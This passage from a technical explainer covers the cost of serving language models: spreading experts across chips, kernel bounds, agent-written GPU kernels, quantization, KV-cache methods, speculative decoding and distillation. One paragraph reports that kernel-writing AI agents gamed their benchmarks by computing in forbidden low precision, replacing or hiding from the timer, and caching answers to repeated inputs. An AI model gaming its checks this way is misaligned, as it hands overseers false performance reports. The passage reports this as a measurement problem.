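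Another technique is to spread the experts over more chips. In a group of eight chips, each holds 32 of DeepSeek R1's 256 experts per layer and reads most of them at every step. In a group of 72, each holds three or four, so it reads far less. Each expert also receives tokens from many more requests at once, so each read of its weights serves more tokens. But the chips must exchange tokens at every layer that contains experts, and the busiest expert delays the rest.

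The gain from spreading experts across many GPUs depends on the hardware. Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens a second per user, a GPU in a GB200 rack produces almost three times as many tokens as a B200, which Nvidia sells in servers of eight. At 130 tokens a second the advantage nearly disappears, because the batches are so small that eight GPUs can handle the work. A software change can spread experts widely within a rack, but spreading them across eight-GPU servers relies on slower links and gains less.

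The interactive test also used multi-token prediction and a router that sends each request to the machine that can process it with the least computation, for instance because that machine already holds part of the request's cache. MLPerf has no earlier interactive result to compare with this one, so it doesn't show how much these techniques added.

Patel and colleagues report that many of AMD's optimizations work well alone but badly together. On the MI355X, running prefill and decode on separate chips should in theory be much better than using a single server, but it was worse at high speeds per user. Patel and colleagues blame kernels and communication routines that AMD hadn't optimized for the combination. So part of the saving that better software could deliver on the MI355X would come from fixing techniques that already run well on Nvidia's chips.

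### Idle capacity between requests

MLPerf and InferenceX leave out the cost of idle time because their chips always, or almost always, have requests waiting. A provider can measure how much of its chips' capacity it uses by dividing the tokens it served in a month by the tokens the same chips would have produced at their benchmark speed. Suppose a service runs at 80% of capacity for eight hours a day and at 20% for the other sixteen, an average of 40%. If it filled the quiet hours to 80% with other work, it would halve its cost per token without making any kernel faster.

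Software can recover idle capacity. A provider can discount work that can wait until night, such as classifying documents, or let several models share one pool of chips, so that the chips can serve one model when demand for another is low. The routing described above also helps, because it keeps requests from queuing on some machines while others sit idle. But these methods only help when there is work to do, and a company that runs a private model for its own office staff may have nothing to process at three in the morning.

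Large providers have probably recovered more of this capacity than small ones, since they serve many time zones and sell discounted batch processing. They don't publish their load, so outsiders can't check. Nvidia says that MLCommons is defining a new benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, to measure deployed services under realistic traffic, which tests of chips alone can't do.

### How far single kernels are from the limit

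Researchers have measured the gap from better kernels more closely than any other part of the software gap, because they can compare each kernel with its own hardware limit. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) took 235 operations from 124 AI models and calculated the least time each could take on a B200, which they call the speed-of-light bound. Like the hardware floor, it is calculated from peak arithmetic speed and peak bandwidth.

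They then had AI agents speed up a plain version of each operation written in PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building AI models. The agents could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, and in later rounds they could build on each other's best solutions. Lin and colleagues score a kernel by how much of the gap it closes:

*score = 1 ÷ (1 + (T − L) ÷ (R − L))*

Here T is the kernel's time, L is the bound and R is the baseline's time. A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. With the plain PyTorch versions as the baseline, the agents' median score was 0.73, so they typically closed a little over 60% of the gap between the baseline and the bound.

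If the baseline takes 50 times as long as the bound, a kernel that closes 60% of the gap still takes about 20 times as long as the bound. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the bound. Some kernels ran ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times as long as the bound.

Huang and colleagues, who describe the tool that calculates the bounds, give average gaps for the same set of operations. The gap is about 10-fold for ordinary operations and short sequences of them, 19-fold for a set of inference kernels from production models, and 36-fold for kernels that use low-precision number formats. They plot the best time achieved on each operation, which suggests the gaps remain after the agents' work, but they don't say which times the averages use. If the averages use plain PyTorch times, the improvements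 that Lin and colleagues report would put the agents' kernels very roughly 4 to 12 times above the bound. The published scores are consistent with both readings, so "10 to 36 times" isn't a reliable estimate of what remains after optimization.

In either case, much of the gap would remain even with the best software. The simplest bound assumes that a chip has unlimited on-chip memory and so reads each number from HBM only once. On KernelBench, an older set of test problems, Huang and colleagues found that single operations in PyTorch took 4.3 times as long as their simplest bound on an H100. When they allowed for the real size of the on-chip memory, the ratio fell to 1.9. The bounds also ignore power limits and overheating, which can slow a chip down.

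Small operations are a further problem for bounds based on peak speeds, which count all unused throughput as room for improvement. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) profiled a heavily optimized attention kernel and found that its main part reached only 18% of the B200's arithmetic throughput and under 2% of its memory throughput. The kernel spends most of its time waiting for data, and each piece of work needs so much on-chip memory that the GPU can't run enough pieces at once to stay busy while it waits. Luo and colleagues think further progress would need a fundamental redesign of the kernel.

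The estimated speedup depends as much on the baseline as on the bound. On KernelBench's 20 complete models, ordinary PyTorch took 10.2 times as long as the fused bound, and PyTorch with its built-in compiler on took 4.8 times as long. A provider that still runs ordinary PyTorch can halve its time by turning on the compiler. Modern serving software already includes that gain and others.

### Agents as kernel writers

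The most striking speedups claimed for AI-written kernels are measured against plain PyTorch. Luo and colleagues used a team of agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to write three kernels for the B200. Humans set the rules and redirected the search when it stalled but never edited the code. The best kernel was 1,101 times as fast as PyTorch. Shui, Ma and colleagues (*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, 2026) gave agents more expert guidance and reached a speedup of 21,078 times on another operation.

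Both groups worked on problems from a contest built around FlashInfer, an open library of inference kernels. FlashInfer already had a kernel for each operation, so comparing against it shows how much of the gain was new.

| Operation | Tested by | FlashInfer vs PyTorch | Agents vs PyTorch | Agents vs FlashInfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tokens for sparse attention | Luo and colleagues | 52× | 1,101× | 21× |
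| | Shui and colleagues | 27× | 494× | 18× |
| Sparse attention | Luo and colleagues | 10× | 181× | 18× |
| | Shui and colleagues | 7× | 217× | 30× |
| Mixture of experts, eight-bit | Luo and colleagues | 47× | 93× | 2.0× |
| | Shui and colleagues | 39× | 64× | 1.6× |
| Gated delta network, prefill | Shui and colleagues | 1,539× | 21,078× | 14× |
| Gated delta network, decode | Shui and colleagues | 7,121× | 7,970× | 1.1× |

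Against existing kernels, the gains range from 1.1-fold to 30-fold. They are largest for the two operations of sparse attention, which DeepSeek introduced only recently. The first picks the 2,048 earlier tokens most relevant to each new token, and the second relates the new token only to those. For the mixture of experts, a much older idea, the agents gained less than twofold in the contest's official evaluation, where Luo and colleagues' kernel was 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer's. The pattern resembles the one for new and mature chips.

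The 1,101-fold figure also depends on the test cases. In 69 of the 128 cases, the text was no longer than 2,048 tokens, so the kernel could select every token without scoring any, while PyTorch's version still scored and sorted them all. Speedups in these cases ranged from 477-fold to 5,366-fold. On longer texts, which sparse attention is meant for, they ranged from 107-fold to 756-fold.

Shui and colleagues also tried a fully autonomous system on the same five operations. Its kernels were slower than the guided ones on all five and slower than FlashInfer's existing kernels on two, including the mixture of experts, where the autonomous kernel ran at about a quarter of FlashInfer's speed. So in early 2026, expert guidance still made a large difference, although newer models may need less of it.

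Agents also cheat, so how far to trust a claimed speedup depends partly on how the testers dealt with cheating. Lin and colleagues rejected 14.5% of the kernels their agents submitted. Most often, the agent had calculated in a less precise number format than the task allowed and converted the result back. Other agents replaced the function that measured time, or hid work where the timer couldn't record it. In early runs by Luo and colleagues, a mixture-of-experts kernel seemed to be over 1,000 times as fast as PyTorch because it stored its first answer and returned it whenever the test repeated the input.

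### From kernels to whole models

A fast kernel lowers the cost of a token only if it works inside a complete model on production software. Oliaro and colleagues tested this with five agent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, over 6,900 hours of agent work. The agents rewrote 132 operations for the B200, and the researchers compared each new kernel with the production kernel for the same operation. Tested individually, the kernels from four of the five systems were on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the production kernels.

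The testers then put the winning kernels into 11 complete models. Each of the five systems supplied two sets of kernels, and only 22 of the 110 combinations ran correctly without changes. Most of the failures with a known cause were conflicts with the compiler or crashes on input sizes that the isolated tests had not covered. Some sets passed every isolated test but ruined the model's output, including one that made an image generator produce nothing but textures.

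After the testers removed the faulty kernels, the average speedup across complete models ranged from 0.96 to 1.25 times, depending on the agent system. The gains were largest where the rewritten kernels took up most of the running time, as in the object-detection model YOLOv10, which ran 2.2 times as fast. Language-model serving speed stayed within 6% of the speed with the production kernels.

The failures to run may be the easier part to fix. Kernels that work alone often fail together, and 26 of the agents' 71 winning kernels for whole layers gave wrong results when the agents' smaller kernels were active beneath them. When the agents wrote the larger kernels on top of the finished smaller ones, they produced 80 correct layer kernels instead of 45. Another system, KDA, reduced failures without a stronger model by adding a process of planning and review to the same Claude model that Claude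 Code uses. All 11 models ran correctly with KDA's kernels after repairs, compared with 6 for Claude Code, even though Claude Code's kernels had been as fast or faster in isolation.

The small size of the gains has a more stubborn cause, which Amdahl's law describes. If an operation takes up a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, then

*overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)*

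Suppose a kernel takes 60% of a program's running time and an agent makes the kernel 1.5 times as fast. The kernel then takes 40% of the original running time and the rest of the program still takes 40%, so the whole program takes 80% as long and runs 1.25 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast kernel would make the program only 2.5 times as fast. A 1,101-fold speedup of an operation that takes 1% of the running time makes the whole program about 1% faster.

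Many of the operations agents do well on are minor in this way. In *Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026), agents optimized operations from four real models. Their best result was a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, that ran 2.83 times as fast as in ordinary PyTorch. If softmax took 5% of that model's running time, the model would run about 3% faster.

Most of a language model's running time goes to large matrix multiplications, which engineers have tuned for years. Luo and colleagues' profile of their mixture-of-experts kernel suggests how much speedup remains. On long inputs, two matrix multiplications take about 77% of the time, so the kernel would be 1.3 times as fast if agents removed everything else. Those multiplications run at about half of the chip's peak throughput. Bringing them to the peak as well would make the kernel about 2.5 times as fast in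 total, but real programs don't reach the peak.

Nvidia's 2.77-fold gain on DeepSeek R1 is consistent with the 6% for agent-written kernels because Nvidia had more room to improve. Its engineers started from first-generation software on a new chip, and they could change how 72 GPUs divided the requests. The agents in *FastKernels* started from mature kernels, and the language models in their tests ran on one or two GPUs, which left little division of work to improve. An owner of new racks can therefore expect more from better scheduling and balancing across chips than from faster individual kernels. The kernel benchmarks don't test whether agents can make those scheduling and balancing improvements.

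## Savings on a finished model without retraining

Better kernels and schedulers run the same calculation faster, but engineers can also reduce the calculation a finished model needs. They can store its weights and KV cache in fewer bits, reuse caches between requests, or have the model check several guessed tokens in one pass. Each method can be tried in days on a few chips. In the formula for chip time per token, storing the weights in fewer bits reduces p, and compressing the cache reduces K. Checking several guessed tokens at once spreads each read of the weights and cache over several tokens.

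### Rounding the weights

Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a much smaller set of values. Nvidia's four-bit format, NVFP4, has only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. To fit weights into this range, the format splits them into groups of 16 and stores one eight-bit scale factor per group, as *Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!* (2026) describes. If the largest weight in a group is 0.12, the scale factor is about 0.02, and a weight of 0.09 becomes 4 × 0.02, or 0.08. Each weight then takes 4.5 bits including its share of the scale factor, so the chip reads 28% as many bytes as before.

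Rounding only the weights to four bits reduces memory traffic but not the work of multiplying, because the chip converts the weights back to 16 bits first. To reduce that work too, engineers must also round the activations, the intermediate results that the chip multiplies by the weights, and the chip needs four-bit multipliers. Blackwell chips have them, and *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured 7,700 trillion four-bit operations a second, 96% of the theoretical peak.

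Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ReQAT*, measured throughput on a B200 with weights, activations and cache in NVFP4. With answers of 2,000 tokens, throughput was 1.8 to 1.9 times that of the 16-bit version, which they attribute mainly to faster arithmetic. With longer answers, the 16-bit version's caches no longer fitted in memory, so its batches shrank and the gain rose to 3.1-fold. A 3.1-fold gain would cut the $0.17 in the first section's example to about $0.05.

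The loss of quality depends heavily on the test. Lee and colleagues converted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning, and scored it on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Test | 16-bit score | Four-bit score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 88.5 | 86.5 | 2.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 90.0 | 84.6 | 5.4 |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | 36.7 | 23.1 | 13.5 |

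They trace the damage to tokens on which the model is almost certain, such as digits and operators. Rounding rarely changes the model's first choice for these tokens, but it makes the other choices more probable, so a program that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities will sometimes pick one of the others. A wrong digit can ruin a long calculation, while a different connecting phrase usually does no harm. Lee and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy only by training the model further.

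Milder rounding is safer. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarizes more than 500,000 evaluations of the Llama 3.1 models by Kurtic and colleagues, who found no measurable loss of accuracy with eight-bit floating-point numbers and a loss of 1% to 3% with eight-bit integers. Four-bit weights with 16-bit activations often matched the eight-bit versions. But four-bit weights can still reduce accuracy. In *Speculative Decoding Meets Quantization* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), rounding only the weights of Llama 3 8B to four bits lowered its score on the programming test HumanEval from 61.6 to 53.0 with a standard method and to 57.9 with a better one. Llama 3 70B lost under four points with the standard method. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 8B model's larger drop amounts to about 14 of them.

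Whether a model still works at four bits can depend on the format. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B fell to nearly random guessing after direct conversion to NVFP4, because its numbers span too wide a range for that format. The same model worked well in a different four-bit format.

Both the chip and the serving software must support the format. *Silicon Showdown* (2026) ran Qwen3 8B in NVFP4 on an RTX 5090, a consumer Blackwell card. With the newer of two versions of Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, the card produced 151 tokens a second, compared with 92 for a 16-bit baseline. With the older version, almost all of that gain disappeared.

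How much a provider can still save depends on the precision it already uses. *The Next 1000x Cost Saving of LLM*, an essay from November 2025, says that many providers already served models in eight bits, and DeepSeek R1's weights are released in eight bits. A provider serving in eight bits has already had the first halving of p, and moving to four bits can halve it at most once more.

Weights can also be stored in fewer bytes without rounding. In *SpecPilot* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents searching for ways to speed up inference developed a 12-bit format that preserves every weight exactly. A 16-bit weight uses eight bits for its exponent, which sets its order of magnitude, but most weights in one part of a matrix have similar magnitudes. The format therefore uses four bits to record each weight's difference from a shared exponent, and a separate list holds the weights that don't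 fit, fewer than one in 10,000. The converted layers of Qwen3.8 27B, an Alibaba model, shrank from 44.7 to 33.6 gigabytes. The first version of the change made the system about 8% faster when serving one request.

### Compressing the KV cache

At large batch sizes, rounding the cache saves more than rounding the weights. The table applies the formula to the earlier example of Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 at $2 an hour, with 2,048 tokens of context.

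| Format | One request: cost per million tokens | Memory full: cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights and cache | $2.71 | $0.056 |
| Eight-bit weights | $1.38 | $0.049 |
| Eight-bit cache | $2.69 | $0.028 |
| Both in eight bits | $1.35 | $0.025 |

When a chip serves one request, nearly all its memory traffic comes from reading weights, so halving their size nearly halves the cost. When its memory is full, most of the traffic comes from caches, and halving their size reduces that traffic and lets the chip hold twice as many conversations. *QuantSpec* (2025) likewise finds, using a roofline model, that weight quantization helps with small batches and short contexts, while cache quantization helps with large batches or long contexts.

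Real gains are smaller, because a server seldom runs exactly at the memory limit. Yildirim, Zeyrek and Chen (2026), in *SpecSearch*, served Qwen3 4B on an RTX 5090 and cut the cache from 16 bits to eight. With 48 requests at once and answers of 4,096 tokens, throughput rose 24%, from 6,813 to 8,479 tokens a second. With answers of up to 256 tokens, the difference was at most 4%, because the cache never filled the memory.

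The cache is harder to round than the weights. Weights never change, so an engineer can spend hours finding the best rounding for them, but the chip must round new cache entries as it writes them at every step. Published results put the safe limit between two and four bits. According to *Unified AI Gateway* (2026), a method called TurboQuant lost no quality at 3.5 bits per number and a little at 2.5. *CommVQ* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported a one-bit cache with a small loss on long-context tests and GSM8K. This let Llama 3.1 8B handle 128,000 tokens on a single RTX 4090, where a 16-bit cache would need about 17 gigabytes on top of the weights. But *Kitty* (2025) found that leading two-bit methods substantially reduced the accuracy of reasoning models, which write much longer answers and so reread the rounded cache many more times. A two-bit result on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence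 of accuracy on long reasoning.

Other methods delete cache entries for tokens that seem unimportant. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026) notes that an entry discarded early may turn out to matter later. For example, if a user mentions an allergy in the first message and asks for a recipe an hour later, the entries recording the allergy may already be gone.

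### Reusing the cache

When a new request begins with text the provider has already processed, the provider can load the stored cache and skip prefill for that part. This saves arithmetic without affecting the answer. The saving is largest for agents, which send their whole history with every step. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens per step for 50 steps sends 2.55 million input tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. At the Opus prices quoted earlier, $5 per million new tokens and $0.50 per million stored ones, the input costs $12.75 without reuse and $1.73 with it, excluding any charge for storage.

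Most of the remaining $1.73 pays for rereading stored text (cache reads). That cost grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps to 100 would roughly quadruple it. *The Next 1000x Cost Saving of LLM* puts cache reads at over half the cost of coding tools.

Cached work can be reused only when requests begin with the same text. Each cache entry depends on all the tokens before it, so changing one word near the start invalidates everything after it. If a document follows different introductions in two requests, the model processes it twice. *Leyline* (2026) reports that a proposal to let vLLM reuse such text, filed in September 2025, was closed as not planned in May 2026. In the agent work that Nishball and colleagues describe, over 90% of the input already came from the cache, so large providers have little left to gain from reusing identical beginnings on that kind of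 traffic.

### Checking several guesses at once

In speculative decoding, a drafter that needs little compute proposes the next few tokens. The main model then processes all of them in one pass, reading the weights and the cache only once, and calculates its own prediction for each position. The software keeps the proposed tokens up to the first wrong one and adds the main model's own token at that point. Even if every proposed token is wrong, the step still yields one token. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the output follows the same probabilities as ordinary decoding.

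The drafter can be a small language model or a few extra layers on the main model, as in multi-token prediction. It can also be a simple program that copies phrases from earlier in the text.

Suppose the drafter guesses d tokens and the model accepts each one with probability a, provided it has accepted those before it. The step yields the model's own token for certain, the first guess with probability a, the second with probability a², and so on:

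*expected tokens per step = 1 + a + a² + … + aᵈ = (1 − aᵈ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)*

With three guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, a step yields 2.95 tokens on average. Each additional guess adds less than the one before, and the average can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − a), where a is the acceptance rate. That limit is five tokens per step at 80% and two at 50%.

Drafting takes time as well. If one guess takes a fraction r of the time of a full step, then

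*speedup = expected tokens per step ÷ (1 + d × r)*

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found a case in which the drafter with the higher acceptance rate gave the smaller speedup. On GSM8K, Llama 3 70B accepted 75% of the guesses from a 1-billion-parameter drafter, and Qwen3 8B accepted 81% from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. But each guess took 12.5% as long as a full step of the Llama model, and an estimated 37.5% as long as a full step of the Qwen model. With three guesses at a time, the formula gives speedups of 2.0 for Llama and 1.4 for Qwen.

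Liu and colleagues also tested multi-token prediction on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, using four H100s. The model ran 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast with it on a set of hard science questions. The acceptance rate fell from 92% for the first guess to 68% for the second and 38% for the third. The model's developers had released only the first of its prediction modules, and the serving software reused that module for the later positions. It wasn't trained for those positions, and an owner can't fix that without more training.

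### Why small batches gain most

The speedup formula assumes that checking four tokens takes no longer than generating one. That is nearly true for a single request, because the arithmetic units are idle while the chip reads the weights. In their SpecPilot work, Li and colleagues timed the matrix multiplications of Qwen3.8 27B on an H100 at 17.9 milliseconds for one token and 18.6 milliseconds for 64.

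In a large batch, other requests already use the arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Checking d guessed tokens multiplies the arithmetic per step by d + 1. Once arithmetic is the limit, the speedup is therefore the expected tokens per step divided by d + 1, which is always below one because rejected guesses displace useful work.

Yildirim and colleagues measured speculative decoding on the RTX 5090, with 15 guesses per step and 256-token answers. It was 3.50 times as fast as plain decoding with two simultaneous requests, 1.21 times with 32, and 0.76 times with 64. *AgentSpec* (2026) also found it slower than plain decoding for coding agents at batch sizes above 32.

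Other results are more favourable. With three guessed tokens, Liu and colleagues still had a 1.21-fold gain for Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 at a batch of 128, down from 1.73-fold for a single request. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) found a larger gain at large batches than at small ones for the same model, though not for the much bigger Llama 4 Maverick. Draft length explains part of the disagreement, since checking 16 tokens uses up spare arithmetic capacity four times as fast as checking four. Context length also matters, because with long contexts the chip spends its time reading caches even when the batch is large, and each accepted guess saves one of those readings.

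Software can therefore use shorter drafts as the batch grows. With 128 requests and answers of 2,048 tokens, the RTX 5090 produced 7,160 tokens a second with plain decoding, 5,550 with drafts of 15 tokens, and 9,530 with drafts of three. Yildirim and colleagues estimate the turning point by multiplying the formula for the best batch size by the share of peak arithmetic speed that the software reaches. Their prediction of 29 requests for the RTX 5090 implies a share of only 25%. At full arithmetic speed, the turning point would be 117 requests, so better kernels would also make speculation useful at larger batches.

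When the provider has promised a certain speed, producing several tokens per step can cut the cost by a much larger factor than the number of tokens. In the earlier example, an H100 serving Llama 3.1 8B at 150 tokens a second per user had time to read only 23 caches per step, at a cost of $0.16 per million tokens. If each step yields 2.95 tokens, it can last 2.95 times as long. The chip then has time for 185 caches, and the cost falls eightfold to $0.02, before counting the cost of drafting. If the chip reaches only a quarter of its peak arithmetic speed, the batch is limited to 71 caches and the cost falls only to $0.05. The same effect explains how Patel and colleagues found a 21-fold saving from multi-token prediction at 150 tokens a second per user.

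### Why the savings don't multiply

Four-bit weights and speculative decoding both save time that arithmetic spends waiting for memory, so once one method has removed the wait, the other has little left to save. The table shows a hypothetical case in which reading 16-bit weights takes 20 milliseconds per step and the batch's arithmetic takes 4. In this case, the acceptance rate is 80%, drafting takes no time, and the chip converts four-bit weights back to 16 bits.

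| Set-up | Reading (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | Tokens per step | Time per token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, no guesses | 20 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| 16-bit weights, three guesses | 20 | 16 | 2.95 | 6.8 |
| Four-bit weights, no guesses | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Four-bit weights, three guesses | 5 | 16 | 2.95 | 5.4 |
| Four-bit weights, one guess | 5 | 8 | 1.8 | 4.4 |

Four-bit weights alone give a 4x speedup, and speculative decoding alone gives 2.95x. Together they give 3.7x, which is less than four-bit weights alone and well below the 11.8x product of the two speedups. Limiting the draft to one guessed token raises the combined speedup to 4.5x.

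Zhang and colleagues observed this conflict on real chips. They combined four-bit weights with EAGLE-2, a drafter that proposes a branching tree of alternatives, with up to 60 tokens in the tree for Llama 3 8B. On an A100, Nvidia's generation before the H100, checking the full tree took less than 1.2 times as long as generating one token with 16-bit weights, and 1.8 times as long with four-bit weights. On the weaker RTX 3090, adding EAGLE-2 to the four-bit model brought no further speedup. Halving the tree slowed the 16-bit model and sped up the four-bit one, as the example would suggest.

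According to the formula, the conflict should be milder on Blackwell chips when the activations also have four bits, because the arithmetic gets faster along with the reading. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested that combination.

Methods also compete for memory capacity, because a drafter needs room for its own weights and cache. In Liu and colleagues' tests, pairing Qwen3 8B with its small drafter raised the cache from 144 to 256 kilobytes per token. When Yildirim and colleagues limited an RTX 5090 to 15.7 gibibytes of memory, adding a drafter cut its cache capacity to 73% of what it had been. At 8 gibibytes, every speculative set-up that fitted was less than half as fast as the best non-speculative one. A provider therefore has to measure the combined saving at the batch size and speed it intends to serve.

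### What makes these methods easy to automate

Most of these choices are settings, and each can be tested within minutes by measuring tokens per second. Yildirim and colleagues needed 360 runs per GPU to try every combination they considered. The best settings were on average 1.36 times as fast as vLLM with its drafter at the default length. The researchers also trained a small language model to predict good settings for a GPU it had no measurements from, and the settings it chose reached 97% of the throughput that full testing achieved.

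Agents can change an inference method as well as its settings. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), a benchmark of agents that optimize AI infrastructure, describes agents that lengthened drafts, enlarged the cache pool and moved stored caches to the host computer's memory. The SpecPilot agents rewrote the speculative decoding method itself. For example, they had the model check a tree of the drafter's alternatives instead of a single chain, after testing the idea offline on recorded guesses. A separate program that the agents couldn't edit accepted a change only if its gain was clearly larger than timing noise. Across several models and two kinds of GPU, the unmodified systems served a single request 4.46 times as fast as plain decoding on average, and the agents' versions served it 10.87 times as fast. For batches, the average speedup rose from 1.94 times to 3.93 times.

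An automated search optimizes whatever its tests measure, and speed is much easier to measure than quality. In *SEIS*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol improve a small serving program for Qwen3 0.6B in two-hour sessions. Each new version had to agree closely with the original program on sample texts. The best version was 3.27 times as fast with single requests and kept its accuracy. But two of the 24 final versions lost about 29 points on a test of finding facts in long inputs. One of those two gained 0.9 points on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, so a search that checked only GSM8K would have accepted it.

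Li and colleagues deliberately broke a system to show how weak checks of task accuracy can be. After the first 2,048 tokens of output, the system favoured every seventh entry in the vocabulary, yet the changes in task accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance. Their better test feeds the new system's output back through the original model and compares each token with the one the original would have chosen. Even the unmodified system disagrees on 0.72% of tokens because of rounding, so they reject a system that disagrees clearly more often or by wider margins. This test gets thousands of comparisons from a single answer instead of one right or wrong mark.

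This test suits speculative decoding, which is supposed to leave the output unchanged. It can't settle whether quantization is acceptable, because a rounded model will choose some different tokens, which may or may not make its answers worse. Measuring the effect takes many long and difficult tasks. On a test where a model scores about 50%, detecting a one-point loss with reasonable confidence takes roughly 20,000 answers from each version. At 16,000 tokens per answer and 5,000 tokens a second, each version needs 18 hours of chip time, or about $53 at $3 an hour. A provider can easily afford this for a final candidate, but not after each of several hundred trials, so it has to use shorter tests during the search, and these miss some of the damage.

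## Savings that need a new training run

Quantization, cache reuse and speculative decoding make a finished model cheaper to run. By training a new model, a developer can also reduce how many weights each token uses, how much cache it adds, and how many tokens the model generates before it answers. These changes save money on chips already installed, but only after training is finished.

### What the training costs

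Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model. The computer makes a prediction, which takes two operations per active weight. It then works back through the layers to find how to adjust each weight, which takes about four more:

*training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that training DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousand B200s sustaining 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would take six weeks to do this. That is about a million chip-hours, which would cost $3.1 million at $3 per chip-hour. Du puts the cost of the actual run at $5.4 million. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Du estimates 115 times as many operations, which would take 100,000 B200s seven weeks at the same speed. Trial runs before the main run add to both the time and the cost.

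Chips can't serve customers while they are training a model. If 1,000 chips spend six weeks training a model that costs half as much to run, they must then serve it for another six weeks, at twice the old output, to make up for the lost tokens. A provider that runs the new model on 10,000 chips catches up in about four days, so the same saving can justify retraining for a large provider but not for a small one.

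### Mixture of experts

A dense model uses every weight for every token. In a mixture of experts, a small part of the model called the router decides which experts process each token. The router and the experts learn together during training, so an owner can't turn a finished dense model into a mixture of experts by changing a setting.

Du calculates that using 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters cuts DeepSeek's arithmetic per token 18-fold compared with a dense model of the same size. That dense model would probably give better answers. A smaller dense model could match DeepSeek's answers, so the saving at equal quality is less than 18-fold, and Du doesn't estimate it.

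Arithmetic on the weights is also only part of the cost. The table applies the earlier formula to a B200 at $3 an hour, with batches so large that reading the weights adds almost nothing to the cost. Both models use DeepSeek's compressed cache.

| Context | Dense, 671 billion active | Mixture of experts, 37 billion active | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | $0.50 | $0.034 | 15× |
| 10,000 tokens | $0.56 | $0.094 | 6× |
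| 100,000 tokens | $1.16 | $0.73 | 1.6× |

Mixture of experts saves a lot on short questions but much less on agents that carry a long history, because most of the computation in long contexts is in attention, which the experts don't affect.

Du also attributes the 63-fold gap in training cost between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.5 to mixture of experts, because American and Chinese companies pay about the same per operation. The gap must then come from the number of operations, but that number depends on model size and the amount of training text as well as on the design.

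### Latent and sparse attention

Long contexts call for a different attention design. DeepSeek R1 compresses its cache with latent attention, in which the model learns the compression during training. At a context of 100,000 tokens on a B200, reading that cache costs $0.73 per million output tokens, while reading Mistral Large 2's uncompressed cache would cost $3.75. The two models differ in other ways, so compression may not explain the whole fivefold gap.

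Sparse attention can save more, because DeepSeek's version uses only 2,048 of the earlier tokens. For a model like R1 with 100,000 tokens of context, that would cut both the cache reading and the attention arithmetic about 50-fold, but the model must still score every earlier token to choose which to use. If scoring took a tenth of the work of full attention, the floor would fall from $0.73 to about $0.11. There is no saving for contexts of 2,048 tokens or fewer, and the model may overlook a token that matters.

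A new attention design also needs new kernels. The first kernels for sparse attention were slow, which is why the agents could make such large gains on them. The owner of a newly trained model may therefore get only part of the saving at first, and the rest over months of ordinary software work.

### Distillation into a smaller model

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the output of a large one. Lee and colleagues tested quantization on one such model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek R1. It uses less than a quarter as many active parameters as R1, and its weights fit on one chip. In their tests it did well on MATH-500 but failed most of the harder AIME problems.

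Distillation can take very little computing. Suppose a teacher model generates a million solutions of 10,000 tokens each. At 5,000 tokens a second per chip, 100 chips can generate them in under six hours. By the formula above, training an 8-billion-parameter student once on that text takes about 150 B200-hours. Generation and training together cost about $2,100 at $3 per chip-hour. Pretraining a new 8-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens would take a thousand times as much arithmetic as training the student, or six days on 1,000 chips. A developer who already has a suitable small model can therefore distil into it almost as quickly as engineers can change serving software, though choosing the examples and checking the student usually takes several attempts.

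A distilled model can't be trained before its teacher exists, so a new ability tends to appear first in an expensive model. Developers sell many cheaper models alongside their best ones, and Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, says mid-tier models have 90% of the flagships' capability at a sixth of the cost. Developers seldom disclose how much of this comes from distillation.

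### Shorter chains of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and each token they write takes chip time. A developer can shorten the working through reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and a program adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score includes a penalty for length, the model learns to stop sooner.

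For agents, taking fewer steps saves more than writing less at each step, because the agent rereads the whole history at every step. In the earlier example of a 50-step agent, adding 22% fewer tokens per step would cut the input cost by 22%, while taking 22% fewer steps would cut it by 34%.

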